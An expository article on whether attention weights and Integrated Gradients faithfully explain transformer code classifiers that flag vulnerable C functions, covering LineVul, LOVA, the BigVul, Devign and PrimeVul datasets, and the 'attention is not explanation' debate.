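# Attention scores and Integrated Gradients as explanations of transformer code classifiers

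## Code classifiers and line-level explanations

A code classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns a label to a piece of source code. In security research, the code is usually a single C or C++ function, and the label is "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable". A vulnerable function contains a mistake an attacker could exploit. Many of these classifiers are transformers, the same type of neural network as today's large language models, but far smaller.

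The label covers the whole function, and functions can be long. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) drew 200 vulnerable functions from open-source projects. Half of them had at least 96 lines, and the longest had 2,411. A developer told only that a function is vulnerable still has to read all of it, so researchers also want a score for each line.

Two methods of scoring lines are common. One uses the attention weights that a transformer already computes while processing its input. The other, Integrated Gradients, measures how the output responds as the input changes step by step from an empty input to the real one. People who use these methods disagree about whether the two pick the same lines, which better reflects what the classifier used, whether either finds the vulnerable line, and whether a miss comes from the explanation or the classifier.

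Small classifiers are no longer the strongest vulnerability detectors. Pinzger and colleagues used agents built on large language models to search a project's files and name the exploitable statements directly. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5, the agents correctly classified 42.0% of pairs consisting of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, compared with 33.8% for the best earlier approach. These agents give their reasons in prose, whereas attention scores and Integrated Gradients are measurements taken inside a network. Most of the evidence about these measurements on code comes from small models whose weights anyone can download.

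### From source code to a single label

CodeBERT is the usual starting point. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, gave it 125 million parameters and the architecture of RoBERTa-base, an earlier model of English text. They trained it to restore hidden words and to spot replaced ones in functions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The functions came in six languages (Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby), so C enters only at the next stage, fine-tuning, where training continues on labelled C and C++ functions. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, built a vulnerability detector this way, and its pipeline is typical. Take a short function:

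```c
1  void greet(const char *name) {
2      char buf[SIZE];
3      strcpy(buf, name);
4      puts(buf);
5  }
```

Line 3 copies the text in `name` into `buf` without checking whether it fits. If the text is too long, the copy overwrites neighbouring memory, an error called a buffer overflow.

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual technique, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, so common words stay whole and rare ones are split. Fu and Tantithamthavorn give the example of the function name `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, which splits into "un", "Prem", "ul", "Sk", "Image", "To", "Prem" and "ul". Programmers often invent names, and the splitting matters. When Fu and Tantithamthavorn switched to whole-word tokens, their detector's F1 score (a combined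 measure of misses and false alarms, where 1 is best) fell from 0.91 to 0.42. In `greet`, `char` would probably stay whole, while `strcpy` might become "str" and "cpy".

The tokenizer then puts a start token before the code and an end token after it. CodeBERT's input is at most 512 tokens long, which leaves 510 for the code itself. The function `greet` needs about thirty, and padding tokens fill the remaining places. If a function is too long, the tokenizer drops everything after the 510th code token. This is common. *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) reports that 426 of its 1,055 vulnerable test functions were truncated. No explanation method can score a line in the dropped part, because the model never received it.

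The model converts each remaining token into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that it looks up in a table learned during training. It then adds a second vector for the token's position. The name `buf` therefore starts with the same token vector on lines 3 and 4 but a different position vector.

Twelve encoder layers then process the vectors in sequence. In each layer, self-attention first mixes information between tokens. For every token, the layer computes a set of attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. These weights determine how much each token in the input contributes to that token's new vector. A small feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Every layer has twelve attention heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights, so a single pass over `greet` produces 144 tables of attention weights. Getting a single attention score for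 a token therefore requires deciding which tables to use and how to combine them.

Feng and colleagues designed the start token so that its final vector can represent the whole sequence. Classifiers of this type pass that vector to a final layer, which in LineVul is a single linear layer. The output is a probability that the function is vulnerable, and the function is labeled "vulnerable" if that probability is above 0.5. Fine-tuning uses only function labels, which don't identify the line that contains the mistake, and no part of the pipeline produces a score for a line.

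### From token scores to line scores

An attribution supplies the missing scores. It is a set of numbers, one for each part of the input, that state how much each part contributed to one particular prediction. For a transformer the parts are tokens, and a developer has little use for the news that "cpy" scored 0.09. Fu and Tantithamthavorn therefore split the token sequence at the newline characters and add up the scores within each line. Pintore and colleagues do the same, and write the score $r_l$ of a line $l$ with $N_l$ tokens as

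$$r_l = \sum_{i=1}^{N_l} r_{l,i}$$

where $r_{l,i}$ is the score of the line's $i$-th token. With invented numbers for `greet`, the sums might look like this:

| Line | Token scores | Line score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nine tokens at 0.02 each | 0.18 |
| 2 | `char` 0.02, `buf` 0.04, `SIZE` 0.05, punctuation 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 3 | `str` 0.11, `cpy` 0.09, `buf` 0.05, `name` 0.06, punctuation 0.03 | 0.34 |
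| 4 | `puts` 0.03, `buf` 0.03, punctuation 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 5 | closing brace 0.01 | 0.01 |

Line 3 ranks first, as it should. Line 1 ranks second because it has the most tokens, although none of them has an especially high score. Summing token scores favours long lines when all the scores are positive, as attention weights always are.

Integrated Gradients can also give negative scores to tokens that pushed the prediction towards "not vulnerable", so the scores within a line may cancel out. If `SIZE` had scored −0.10, line 2 would have dropped to −0.02 and looked irrelevant, even though one of its tokens had a sizeable effect. Adding up absolute values avoids this. Pintore and colleagues tried both ways of adding up the scores and obtained very similar results, so the choice may matter less than it does in this example, at least for the overlap measure they used.

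Attention scores are model-specific because they exist only in networks with attention layers, whereas Integrated Gradients works on any differentiable network. It needs only gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the input numbers change. Fu and Tantithamthavorn call Integrated Gradients "model-agnostic", while Pintore and colleagues call it "architecture-agnostic". The second term is more exact, because some models have no gradients to integrate. One example is a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees and one of the baselines in the LineVul experiments. Computing gradients also requires access to the model's internal weights, so Integrated Gradients is not a black-box method, which would need only the model's inputs and outputs. Neither method can be used on a classifier that a company offers only through a web service.

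### Faithfulness and localisation

People judge line scores by their faithfulness and their localisation, and much of the argument about these methods comes from confusing the two. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what the model used for its prediction. Localisation is how well the highest-scoring lines match the lines labelled vulnerable.

Pintore and colleagues describe a CodeBERT classifier that correctly labelled a function named `path_name` as vulnerable. According to the dataset, the flaw is in a call to `strcpy`, the same unchecked copy as in `greet`. The high attention scores fell on other lines, including one that calls `memcpy`, which copies a stated number of bytes. In the classifier's training data, `memcpy` appeared in 766 of 10,018 vulnerable functions and `strcpy` in only 36, so Pintore and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to treat `memcpy` as a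 sign of vulnerability. If they are right, scoring the `memcpy` line highest reflects the classifier's behaviour correctly but directs the reader away from the bug. The evidence for their explanation is limited, because `memcpy` may be just as frequent in safe functions and the attention scores may not be faithful to the classifier.

A method can also locate bugs perfectly without being faithful to a classifier. For example, a plain text search for `strcpy` always finds line 3 of `greet`, but it doesn't involve a classifier. An attribution method could likewise match the labels well merely because it favours the kind of line that tends to contain bugs.

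Faithfulness and localisation need different tests. Testing faithfulness requires changing the input or the model, for instance by removing the highest-scoring tokens and checking whether the prediction changes. Localisation can be tested just by comparing the scores with line-level labels, but few datasets have them.

### Three datasets and their labels

Three collections of C and C++ functions account for much of the work on these classifiers. Pintore and colleagues, who trained models on all three, give these sizes:

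| Dataset | Functions | Vulnerable | Share vulnerable | Line labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 188,636 | 10,900 | 5.8% | yes |
| Devign | 27,318 | 12,460 | 45.6% | no |
| PrimeVul | 235,768 | 6,968 | 3.0% | no |

*A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced BigVul. Fan and colleagues started from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public register of known vulnerabilities, followed its links to projects on GitHub and extracted the code changes that repaired each flaw. The dataset covers 3,754 vulnerabilities of 91 types in 348 projects. Its functions are labelled automatically. If a repair changed a function, the old version counts as vulnerable, while the new version and any functions the repair didn't change count as safe.

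For *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) filtered the change histories of four large C projects for security-related keywords. Four security researchers then spent about 600 hours manually deciding which of the remaining changes actually fixed a vulnerability. The researchers labelled whole changes, and every function in a change inherited its label. Zhou and colleagues released two of the resulting datasets. This procedure produced a near-even split between vulnerable and safe functions, whereas vulnerable functions are rare in ordinary code. Devign has no line labels, but *ActiveClean* (2023) later used a trained model to generate about 9,000 of them for some 5,000 vulnerable functions from FFmpeg, one of the four projects.

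In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to build a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, by merging BigVul with three similar collections and removing duplicates. They kept a "vulnerable" label only if the function was the only one the repair changed, or if the official description of the vulnerability named either the function or a file in which the repair changed no other function. They also split the data by date, so that models train on older code and are tested on newer code. They left out Devign because many of its changes had nothing to do with security, and they put the share of correct "vulnerable" labels at 24% for Devign and 25% for BigVul.

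Of the three datasets, only BigVul can be used to test localisation, though its labels are noisy. Pintore and colleagues therefore ran all their tests on it, including tests of models they had trained on Devign or PrimeVul.

BigVul's line labels mark the lines that the security fix changed. Fu and Tantithamthavorn count 44,603 of them, 0.88% of all lines in the dataset. Within the vulnerable functions, the median share of labelled lines is 7%, with quartiles of 2.5% and 20%. This spread is wide enough to affect any average, because a line picked at random has at least a 20% chance of being labelled in a quarter of the functions and at most a 2.5% chance in another quarter.

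The lines changed by a fix are not always the vulnerable lines, as `greet` shows. If the programmer replaces `strcpy` with a copy function that respects the size of `buf`, the fix modifies line 3, and line 3 gets the label. An equally good fix inserts a check above line 3 that returns early when `name` is too long. This changes no existing line, so the old version of the function has no labelled line. Ouchebara and Dupont (2026), in *Beyond the Diff*, found no labelled lines in 27.3% of the vulnerable C and C++ functions in their own, newer collection.

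*LineVD* (2022) uses a wider definition that also labels every line whose execution or data depends on the added code. In `greet`, this would include lines 3 and 4, since both now run only if the check passes. *StagedVulBERT* (2024), like LineVul, labels only the modified lines, so results on BigVul from different papers do not always refer to the same target.

Pinzger and colleagues measured how many exploitable statements a fix changes. A large language model picked out the statements an attacker would exploit in their 200 PrimeVul functions, and two members of the team checked its answers against the code and the fix. The fixes had modified only 37% of the 380 statements on the final list. In 113 of the functions, the fix changed no exploitable statements. If the changed lines were the standard, an attribution that ranked an exploitable statement first in one of those functions would be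 counted as wrong.

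## The case for reading attention scores

Reading attention weights as line scores reuses numbers that have already helped to produce the label.

### Attention weights and attention received

Each attention head works with three vectors per token. It multiplies the token's current vector by three matrices learned in training, which gives a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much attention one token gives another, and the values are the content that then moves between tokens. With the vectors of all tokens stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, Fu and Tantithamthavorn give the standard formula:

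$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ has one entry for every ordered pair of tokens, the dot product of one token's query with another's key. The length of a key vector, $d_k$, is 64 in CodeBERT, because the 768 numbers of a token's vector are split among twelve heads. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the dot products from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function takes the exponential of every entry and divides it by the total of the exponentials in its row, so each row becomes positive attention weights that add up to 1. In the resulting matrix $A$, the entry $A_{i,j}$ is the weight on token $j$ in the output for token $i$. Multiplying $A$ by $V$ makes each token's output a weighted average of all the value vectors.

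Suppose one head sees only `strcpy`, `buf` and `name`, each as a single token, and produces these invented weights:

| Token giving attention | to `strcpy` | to `buf` | to `name` | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| `buf` | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| `name` | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Attention received** | **1.8** | **0.9** | **0.3** | 3.0 |

The usual score for a token is the attention it receives, which is the sum of its column in the attention matrix. Here `strcpy` scores highest, followed by `buf` and then `name`. Row sums can't rank the tokens because softmax makes every row sum to 1.

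The two sums are easy to confuse on paper. Pintore and colleagues define $A_{i,j}$ as above, and then define the relevance of token $i$ in layer $m$ as

$$r_i=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{J}A^{(m)}_{h,i,j}$$

for $H$ heads and $J$ tokens. Taken literally, this adds along the row. With twelve heads every token would score exactly 12, and a line's score would be twelve times its number of tokens. Line 1 of `greet`, with nine tokens, would come first with 108 whatever the classifier had learned. The equation is unchanged in the journal version by Pintore and colleagues. Their experiments can't have followed it literally, though, since the first and last layers would then have given identical results, and they report different ones. Their text also describes the weight as attention "assigned to" the token being scored, so their code probably sums down the column. Anyone who reimplements the method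 from the equation alone will get a ranking by line length.

Column sums don't remove the length effect entirely. Each head has $J$ rows that each sum to 1, so its $J$ tokens receive an average attention of 1. A nine-token line whose tokens receive average attention gets 9 from each head, and the tokens in a three-token line must average three times as much for the line to match it.

### What "attention score" leaves open

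CodeBERT has 144 tables of attention weights, each with 512 rows and 512 columns, for a total of nearly 38 million numbers. Two papers that both report "attention scores" may have reduced these to one number per token in different ways.

The information that attention weights can depend on varies by layer. In the first layer, queries and keys come from vectors that contain only a token's identity and position. The dot product between `strcpy` and `buf` is therefore the same whether or not an earlier line checks the length of `name`. By the twelfth layer, the vectors contain information from the whole function, so the weights can reflect context, but the vector at the position of `buf` no longer represents `buf` alone.

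Combining heads is simpler if all of them count equally, since summing and averaging give the same ranking. Selecting particular heads, or taking the largest weight across heads, can change the ranking. The start and end tokens belong to no line, so an implementation normally drops their columns. However, any attention they receive leaves less for the code tokens, and their rows may still count towards the columns of other tokens.

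Attention received adds up the weights a token gets from all tokens. This is hard to justify in the last layer, because the classifier uses only the start token's final vector. The start token's row is therefore the only one in that layer that can affect the label, and a column sum mixes it with up to 511 irrelevant rows. In earlier layers every row can matter, since later layers may carry its result to the start token.

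*LeanCode* (2025) raises a similar objection to DietCode, an earlier method that also shortens code inputs by removing unimportant tokens. DietCode averages the attention a given code token gets across a whole dataset and treats the average as that token's importance everywhere. In the *LeanCode* experiments, the same token's weight varied widely between contexts. The experiments also led LeanCode to use the start token's attention for classification tasks, instead of attention from all tokens.

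Published accounts of LineVul, the best-known detector with attention-based line scores, disagree about which layers the scores come from. Fu and Tantithamthavorn write that they summarise the scores from each of the twelve encoder blocks. Pintore and colleagues write that LineVul explicitly uses the first layer, and say they test that layer for this reason. The method description in the LineVul paper doesn't single out the first layer, so Pintore and colleagues may have taken this from the released code. CodeBERT has twelve layers and twelve heads per layer, so a loop over the heads of one layer could easily be mistaken for a loop over all the layers. That would explain the disagreement, but it is a guess.

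If Pintore and colleagues are right, LineVul's line scores come from attention weights that the model computes before any token has received information from another. The scores can then show that certain tokens in certain positions attract attention, but they cannot reflect anything the model later computes about how the lines of the function fit together.

### Why use attention at all

The main argument for reading attention scores is that attention is part of the model's computation. If a head's attention weight from one token to another is close to zero, almost no information passes from the second token to the first in that head. Fu and Tantithamthavorn call this kind of explanation intrinsic, and they call techniques applied to a finished model from outside extrinsic. Integrated Gradients is extrinsic. It also has to run the model on mixtures of the real input and an empty one, most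 of which don't correspond to any possible piece of code.

Attention scores also take little extra computation to obtain, because the call that returns the prediction can return the weights too. A tutorial for Captum, a software library of explanation methods, shows this for BERT, the language model on whose design CodeBERT is based. The tutorial's code reads out the matrices for all twelve layers and twelve heads along with the model's answer. Integrated Gradients needs a forward pass and a gradient computation for each step between the empty and the real input. These extra passes require significant computation when a tool scans a large codebase.

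Attention also requires no baseline input. A user of Integrated Gradients must choose a baseline to represent an "empty" function and the number of steps from it to the actual input, and both choices can change the scores. Attention weights depend only on the model and the code. However, the user still has to choose which layers, heads and queries to read, which reduces this advantage because there is no more agreement on those choices than on the baseline.

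Fu and Tantithamthavorn use these properties to locate vulnerable lines, relying on the intuition that the tokens that contributed most to the prediction are likely to be the vulnerable ones. This assumes that high attention means a large contribution, a claim about faithfulness that, as they acknowledge, other researchers dispute. It also assumes that the classifier bases its prediction on the bug. If both assumptions hold, attention will find vulnerable lines, but finding them doesn't establish either assumption, as the plain text search for `strcpy` illustrates.

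### LineVul against Integrated Gradients

A result from LineVul made attention the usual choice for code. Fu and Tantithamthavorn introduced LineVul as an improvement on IVDetect, a detector that represents a function as a graph of dependent statements and explains its prediction by selecting part of the graph. Their motivating example is `unPremulSkImageToPremul`, a function whose ninth line declares a variable with the wrong type, which allows a write outside the intended memory. IVDetect's explanation covered lines 5, 7, 8 and 9, while LineVul's attention scores pointed to line 9.

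For the systematic test, they fine-tuned CodeBERT on 80% of BigVul, used 10% to select the best version of the model, and kept the remaining 10% for testing. They then took the vulnerable functions in the test set that the classifier had correctly flagged and ranked the lines of each by attention. On the same classifier they ran five methods based on gradients or on differences in activation:

- Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG), the form of Integrated Gradients that works at an internal layer such as the embeddings.
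- Saliency, which takes the size of the gradient at the real input alone.
- DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input.
- DeepLiftSHAP and GradientSHAP, two ways of approximating SHAP values, which divide the output among the inputs by a rule from game theory.

They added Cppcheck, a conventional program that searches C and C++ code for known error patterns and uses no classifier.

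Their main measure was Top-10 Accuracy, the share of functions with at least one labelled line among the ten highest-scoring lines. Attention reached 65%. For the five other attribution methods the text gives only a range, 52% to 58%, but the bar chart puts LIG at 53%, next to last among them. The *LineVul Replication Package* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) confirms this figure and adds results for shorter lists:

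| Method | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Top-10 | Effort for 20% recall | Recall within 1% of lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10% | 31% | 46% | 65% | 0.75% | 24% |
| LIG | 9% | 22% | 36% | 53% | 1.06% | 19% |
| Saliency | 6% | 21% | 36% | 58% | 1.51% | 13% |
| DeepLift | 8% | 23% | 35% | 57% | 1.51% | 13% |
| DeepLiftSHAP | 8% | 23% | 35% | 57% | 1.51% | 13% |
| GradientSHAP | 8% | 24% | 34% | 52% | 1.60% | 13% |
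| Cppcheck | 7% | 9% | 12% | 15% | 13% | 4% |

The last two columns describe an analyst working through the whole test set of 18,864 functions and 504,886 lines. Fu and Tantithamthavorn sorted the functions by their predicted probability of being vulnerable, and the lines of the flagged functions by line score. "Effort" is the share of all lines the analyst reads before finding 20% of the labelled ones, so lower is better. The analyst reads 3,786 lines with attention and about 5,350 with LIG. An analyst who stops after 1% of the lines finds 24% of the labelled lines with attention and 19% with LIG. Much of the success on both measures comes from the classifier, which determines which functions the analyst opens. All the attribution methods share that classifier, so the differences between them come from the line scores.

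The twelve-point gap in Top-10 Accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier found 86% of the vulnerable test functions, so the comparison covers roughly 900 of them, and the gap is around five standard errors. Attention's lead for the top line alone is one percentage point, which could easily be chance, so a developer who checks only the first suggestion would do about as well with LIG. LIG's rank also depends on the measure. Only GradientSHAP has a lower Top-10 Accuracy, but LIG comes second to attention on the two whole-test-set measures.

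Fu and Tantithamthavorn also counted false alarms, the unlabelled lines an analyst reads in a function before reaching the first labelled one. They report a median of 1 for attention and 3 to 4 for the other attribution methods. The replication package lists higher figures, 4.56 for attention and 8.31 for LIG. These are presumably averages, which a few functions can pull up if their first labelled line ranks very low. The median of 1 is hard to reconcile with the table's Top-3 accuracy of 31%, because it means that at least half the functions have a labelled line in the first two places. Fu and Tantithamthavorn must have computed the two measures over different sets of functions or in different ways. Attention has fewer false alarms than LIG in both sets of figures, so the ranking seems more reliable than the size of the difference.

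Top-10 Accuracy is also easy to achieve on short functions. Fu and Tantithamthavorn point out that 1,840 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions in BigVul have fewer than ten lines, so a top-ten list includes every line of them. Their shorter lists address this, and attention stays ahead on all of them. The test also leaves out functions that the classifier missed, so the 65% figure overstates what a user would see. Counting the missed functions as failures lowers it to about 56%.

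The LineVul paper's comparison clearly favours attention over LIG, but the paper gives few details of the LIG setup. It omits the baseline input, which affects LIG's scores, and the number of steps, which affects their numerical accuracy. It also doesn't explain whether negative LIG scores could cancel positive ones in the line sums. Fu and Tantithamthavorn may have used sensible settings, but a reader can't tell whether LIG lost because of the method or because of how they set it up. They also left out a ranking of lines by number of tokens, which would have shown how much of attention's lead comes from the advantage long lines have.

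They conclude that attention outperforms the other techniques and recommend it for making transformer models more explainable. Their measurements support the first claim only for finding the lines that a security fix changed, with one trained classifier and one dataset. The recommendation goes beyond this evidence, because they never changed the input or the model to see which lines the prediction depends on.

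### Attention changes in large language models

LineVul reads the model's attention without changing it. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-based Code Vulnerability Localization*, extended the idea to large language models with LOVA, a method that shifts the model's attention and measures the response. They started with a small experiment in which they planted a vulnerability at line 70 of a clean program and asked a model to find it. The model wrongly named lines 18, 82 and 92, which also had more attention than the other lines, while line 70 had little. In this case attention matched the model's wrong answer and not the location of the bug, much as a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction would.

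They then told the model to pay attention to line 70. Its attention to that line rose sharply, and it now identified the vulnerability. When they gave the same instruction for the clean version of the program, attention to line 70 rose only slightly and the model raised no false alarm. The experiment involves a single program, but it suggested the method, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *If LLMs Would Just Look*, a revised version of the paper, describe in these steps:

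1. Number the lines of the program and write a base prompt that asks for vulnerabilities. For each line, write a second prompt that also tells the model to pay attention to that line's number.
2. Run the model on every prompt and collect the attention weights. A 1,000-token prompt gives a model with 32 layers and 32 heads at least half a billion of them.
3. Add up the heads but keep the layers separate. Use only the attention that the last token gives, because in this type of model each token sees only what precedes it, and the last token alone sees the whole prompt. Then add up the weights within each line.
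4. Subtract the base prompt's values from those of each highlighted prompt, and keep the differences for the highlighted line and for the instructions.
5. Feed these differences to a Bi-LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in both directions, which gives each line a probability of being vulnerable.

LOVA loses most of the simplicity that made attention appealing for LineVul. A 60-line function, the average length in the BigVul sample that Li and colleagues used, takes 61 passes through a model with eight billion parameters. The Bi-LSTM needs line labels for training, whereas LineVul trains on function labels alone. LOVA also assumes that every input contains a vulnerability, so its scores don't explain a classifier's decision. Li and colleagues considered a simpler method, summing the attention differences at suitable positions, but regarded it as a coarse heuristic that can rank lines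 without locating vulnerabilities accurately.

They tested LOVA with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 functions from BigVul and on 1,000 C files averaging 230 lines from CVEFixes, another collection of repaired vulnerabilities. For comparison they asked the same model for the vulnerable lines directly, and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which it reasons step by step first. They also tested three altered versions of LOVA. All figures are percentages:

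| Method | BigVul F1 | BigVul Top-1 | CVEFixes F1 | CVEFixes Top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOVA | 19.5 | 24.5 | 15.5 | 35.8 |
| Marks in the code instead of line numbers | 17.6 | 22.3 | 14.3 | 30.2 |
| Attention averaged into vectors of fixed length | 15.0 | 21.1 | 6.3 | 22.1 |
| Each line classified without its neighbours | 18.0 | 22.7 | 14.2 | 32.0 |
| Direct answer | 13.1 | 20.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
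| Chain of thought | 9.0 | 23.0 | 2.9 | 7.3 |

LOVA's advantage is greatest on long inputs. On whole files, its F1 is 5.3 times that of chain of thought, the figure Li and colleagues quote in their abstract. On single functions, the case closest to LineVul, its Top-1 accuracy is only 1.5 points higher than chain of thought's. The comparison also favours LOVA because its Bi-LSTM was trained on labelled lines from the same dataset, while the other methods only prompted the model.

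Averaging the attention cuts F1 on whole files from 15.5% to 6.3%, a much larger drop than either of the other two changes causes. This is reasonable evidence that the pattern of attention across layers and lines contains information about where the vulnerability is, and that averaging loses some of it.

None of the three versions tests the line-by-line prompts without attention. Li and colleagues could have asked the model about each line and used the probability of a "yes" as the score, or trained the Bi-LSTM on the model's internal vectors. Without such a test, the gain could come mainly from making the model look at every line. Their experiment with line 70 suggests this, since telling the model to look there was enough to correct its written answer, without anyone reading its attention weights. Li and colleagues credited the prompting in their revised title, which continues "Simple Line-by-line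 Checking Improves Vulnerability Localization". The journal version, *Attention Is All You Need for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Localization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), returned to the original title and kept the hypothesis that vulnerable lines naturally attract more attention. The line-70 experiment is a counterexample to that hypothesis in its plain form, because the vulnerable line stood out only after the prompt had pointed to it.

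## Objections to attention scores, and repaired versions

LineVul's line scores rest on the assumption that a token with high attention contributed a lot to the prediction. Researchers have debated that assumption since 2019, mostly using experiments with English text classifiers.

### Different weights, same prediction

If attention explains a prediction, moving the attention to other words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this mainly on Bi-LSTM classifiers. These classifiers produce one vector per word, assign each word a weight with a single attention layer, and predict the label from the weighted average of the vectors.

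In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times. In many texts the prediction hardly moved, even where one word had held a large share of the attention. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights were highest on "waste" and the adversarial ones on "was", and the model's output was 0.01 both times. Attention and gradients also ranked words differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

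The exception was the task of detecting diabetes from patients' hospital notes. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling the attention weights changed its output considerably. Jain and Wallace suspect that these predictions depend on a few telling words. A code classifier that relies on a few function names might also be sensitive to shuffling.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of moving them, by setting a weight to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. They then checked whether the label changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of test texts kept their label both when the highest weight was removed and when a random one was. Serrano and Smith also removed weights one after another, in order of attention or gradient, until the label changed. In every model that mixes information between words before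 the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. Attention still beat a random order in many cases, so they call it a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from adversarial weights. They replied that attention offers one explanation, and that the existence of another doesn't make the first one false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, rather than using weights computed by a trained network.

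Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete adversarial models to copy the original predictions with different attention. The models succeeded, though their attention differed less from the original than in Jain and Wallace's results. On film reviews, one adversarial model reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. Its F1 was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with adversarial weights. This suggests that the original weights contained usable information about which words matter and that the adversarial weights mostly didn't, although the adversarial weights did equally well on one medical dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concluded that their adversarial models should concern anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation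 of a prediction.

These experiments provide weaker evidence about CodeBERT than their titles suggest. As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, the debate mostly concerns Bi-LSTMs with a single attention mechanism. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argue that attention in such a classifier is just a gate. Each weight depends on the word's own vector and a fixed learned vector, so it scales that word's contribution up or down, and the rest of the network can learn to work without it. In a transformer, each weight depends on a pair of tokens. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of a fine-tuned BERT, its accuracy dropped substantially, even when it classified single texts.

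That result shows that transformers depend on their attention weights, but not that the tokens with the highest weights matter most, because shuffling damages the whole computation. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) cites earlier work in which more targeted changes to self-attention produced different attention patterns with only a small drop in performance.

There is also a mathematical version of the objection, specific to transformers. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked whether a head's output determines its attention weights. Let $T$ contain the value vectors of all tokens after the head's output matrix has transformed them. The head's output is then $AT$, and any matrix $\tilde{A}$ with $\tilde{A}T=0$ can be added without effect:

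$$(A+\tilde{A})\,T = AT$$

Value vectors in BERT and CodeBERT have 64 dimensions. With 512 tokens, each row of $A$ has 512 weights, but fixing the output places at most 64 independent constraints on them, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds one more. The weights can therefore change in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output. Softmax weights are all positive, and small enough changes keep them positive. `greet` has about thirty tokens, too few for this problem to arise if the model masks the padding, but a function of a dozen similar lines would be long enough.

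Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts from $A$ the part that $T$ maps to zero. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, the correlation between effective and raw attention fell as the passages grew longer. Effective attention can be negative, which makes it harder to read as a share. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection that keeps the weights a probability distribution.

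Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply applies here too, because the model did compute one particular $A$. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) also points out that Brunner and colleagues analysed only how a head uses its weights, and that producing those weights from queries and keys restricts the possible alternatives. The more practical consequence for line scores is that part of the raw attention on a long function may have no effect on the head's output.

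### The missing value vector

An attention weight is only one factor in what a token passes on. The other is the value vector, which the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output for token $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j A_{i,j}\,f(x_j)$$

where $f(x_j)$ is the transformed value vector of token $j$. They propose measuring the length, or norm, of each term, $\lVert A_{i,j}f(x_j)\rVert$. If $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, token $j$ contributes almost nothing, however large its weight.

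In the earlier example with three tokens, suppose the value norms are 0.1, 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the attention received changes the ranking:

| Token | Attention received | Value norm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| `strcpy` | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| `buf` | 0.9 | 2 | 1.80 |
| `name` | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |

`strcpy` falls from first place to last. These invented norms vary more than real ones usually do. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the norms within a BERT head typically stay within 22% of their average, although in the most variable head they ranged from about 1 to 12.7.

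The correction matters most for separators and very common words, because raw attention overstates how much information comes from them. For BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage, weight and norm had a rank correlation of −0.69, so large weights tended to go with short vectors and the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for all other tokens. Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights showed no such pattern.

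Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, repeated the analysis on CodeBERT with 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. They also compared both measures with the syntax tree, the nested structure into which a compiler parses code. For each head, they calculated the percentage of token pairs scoring above 0.3 that shared a parent in the tree. For Python, the best head in layer 2 reached 83.4% with norms and 54.8% with attention weights. The figures were 76.7% and 38.8% in layer 4, and 48.1% and 37.4% in layer 12. Attention weights did slightly better in layers 3 and 7. Saad and Sharma report two different sets of figures for layer 10, one favouring each measure.

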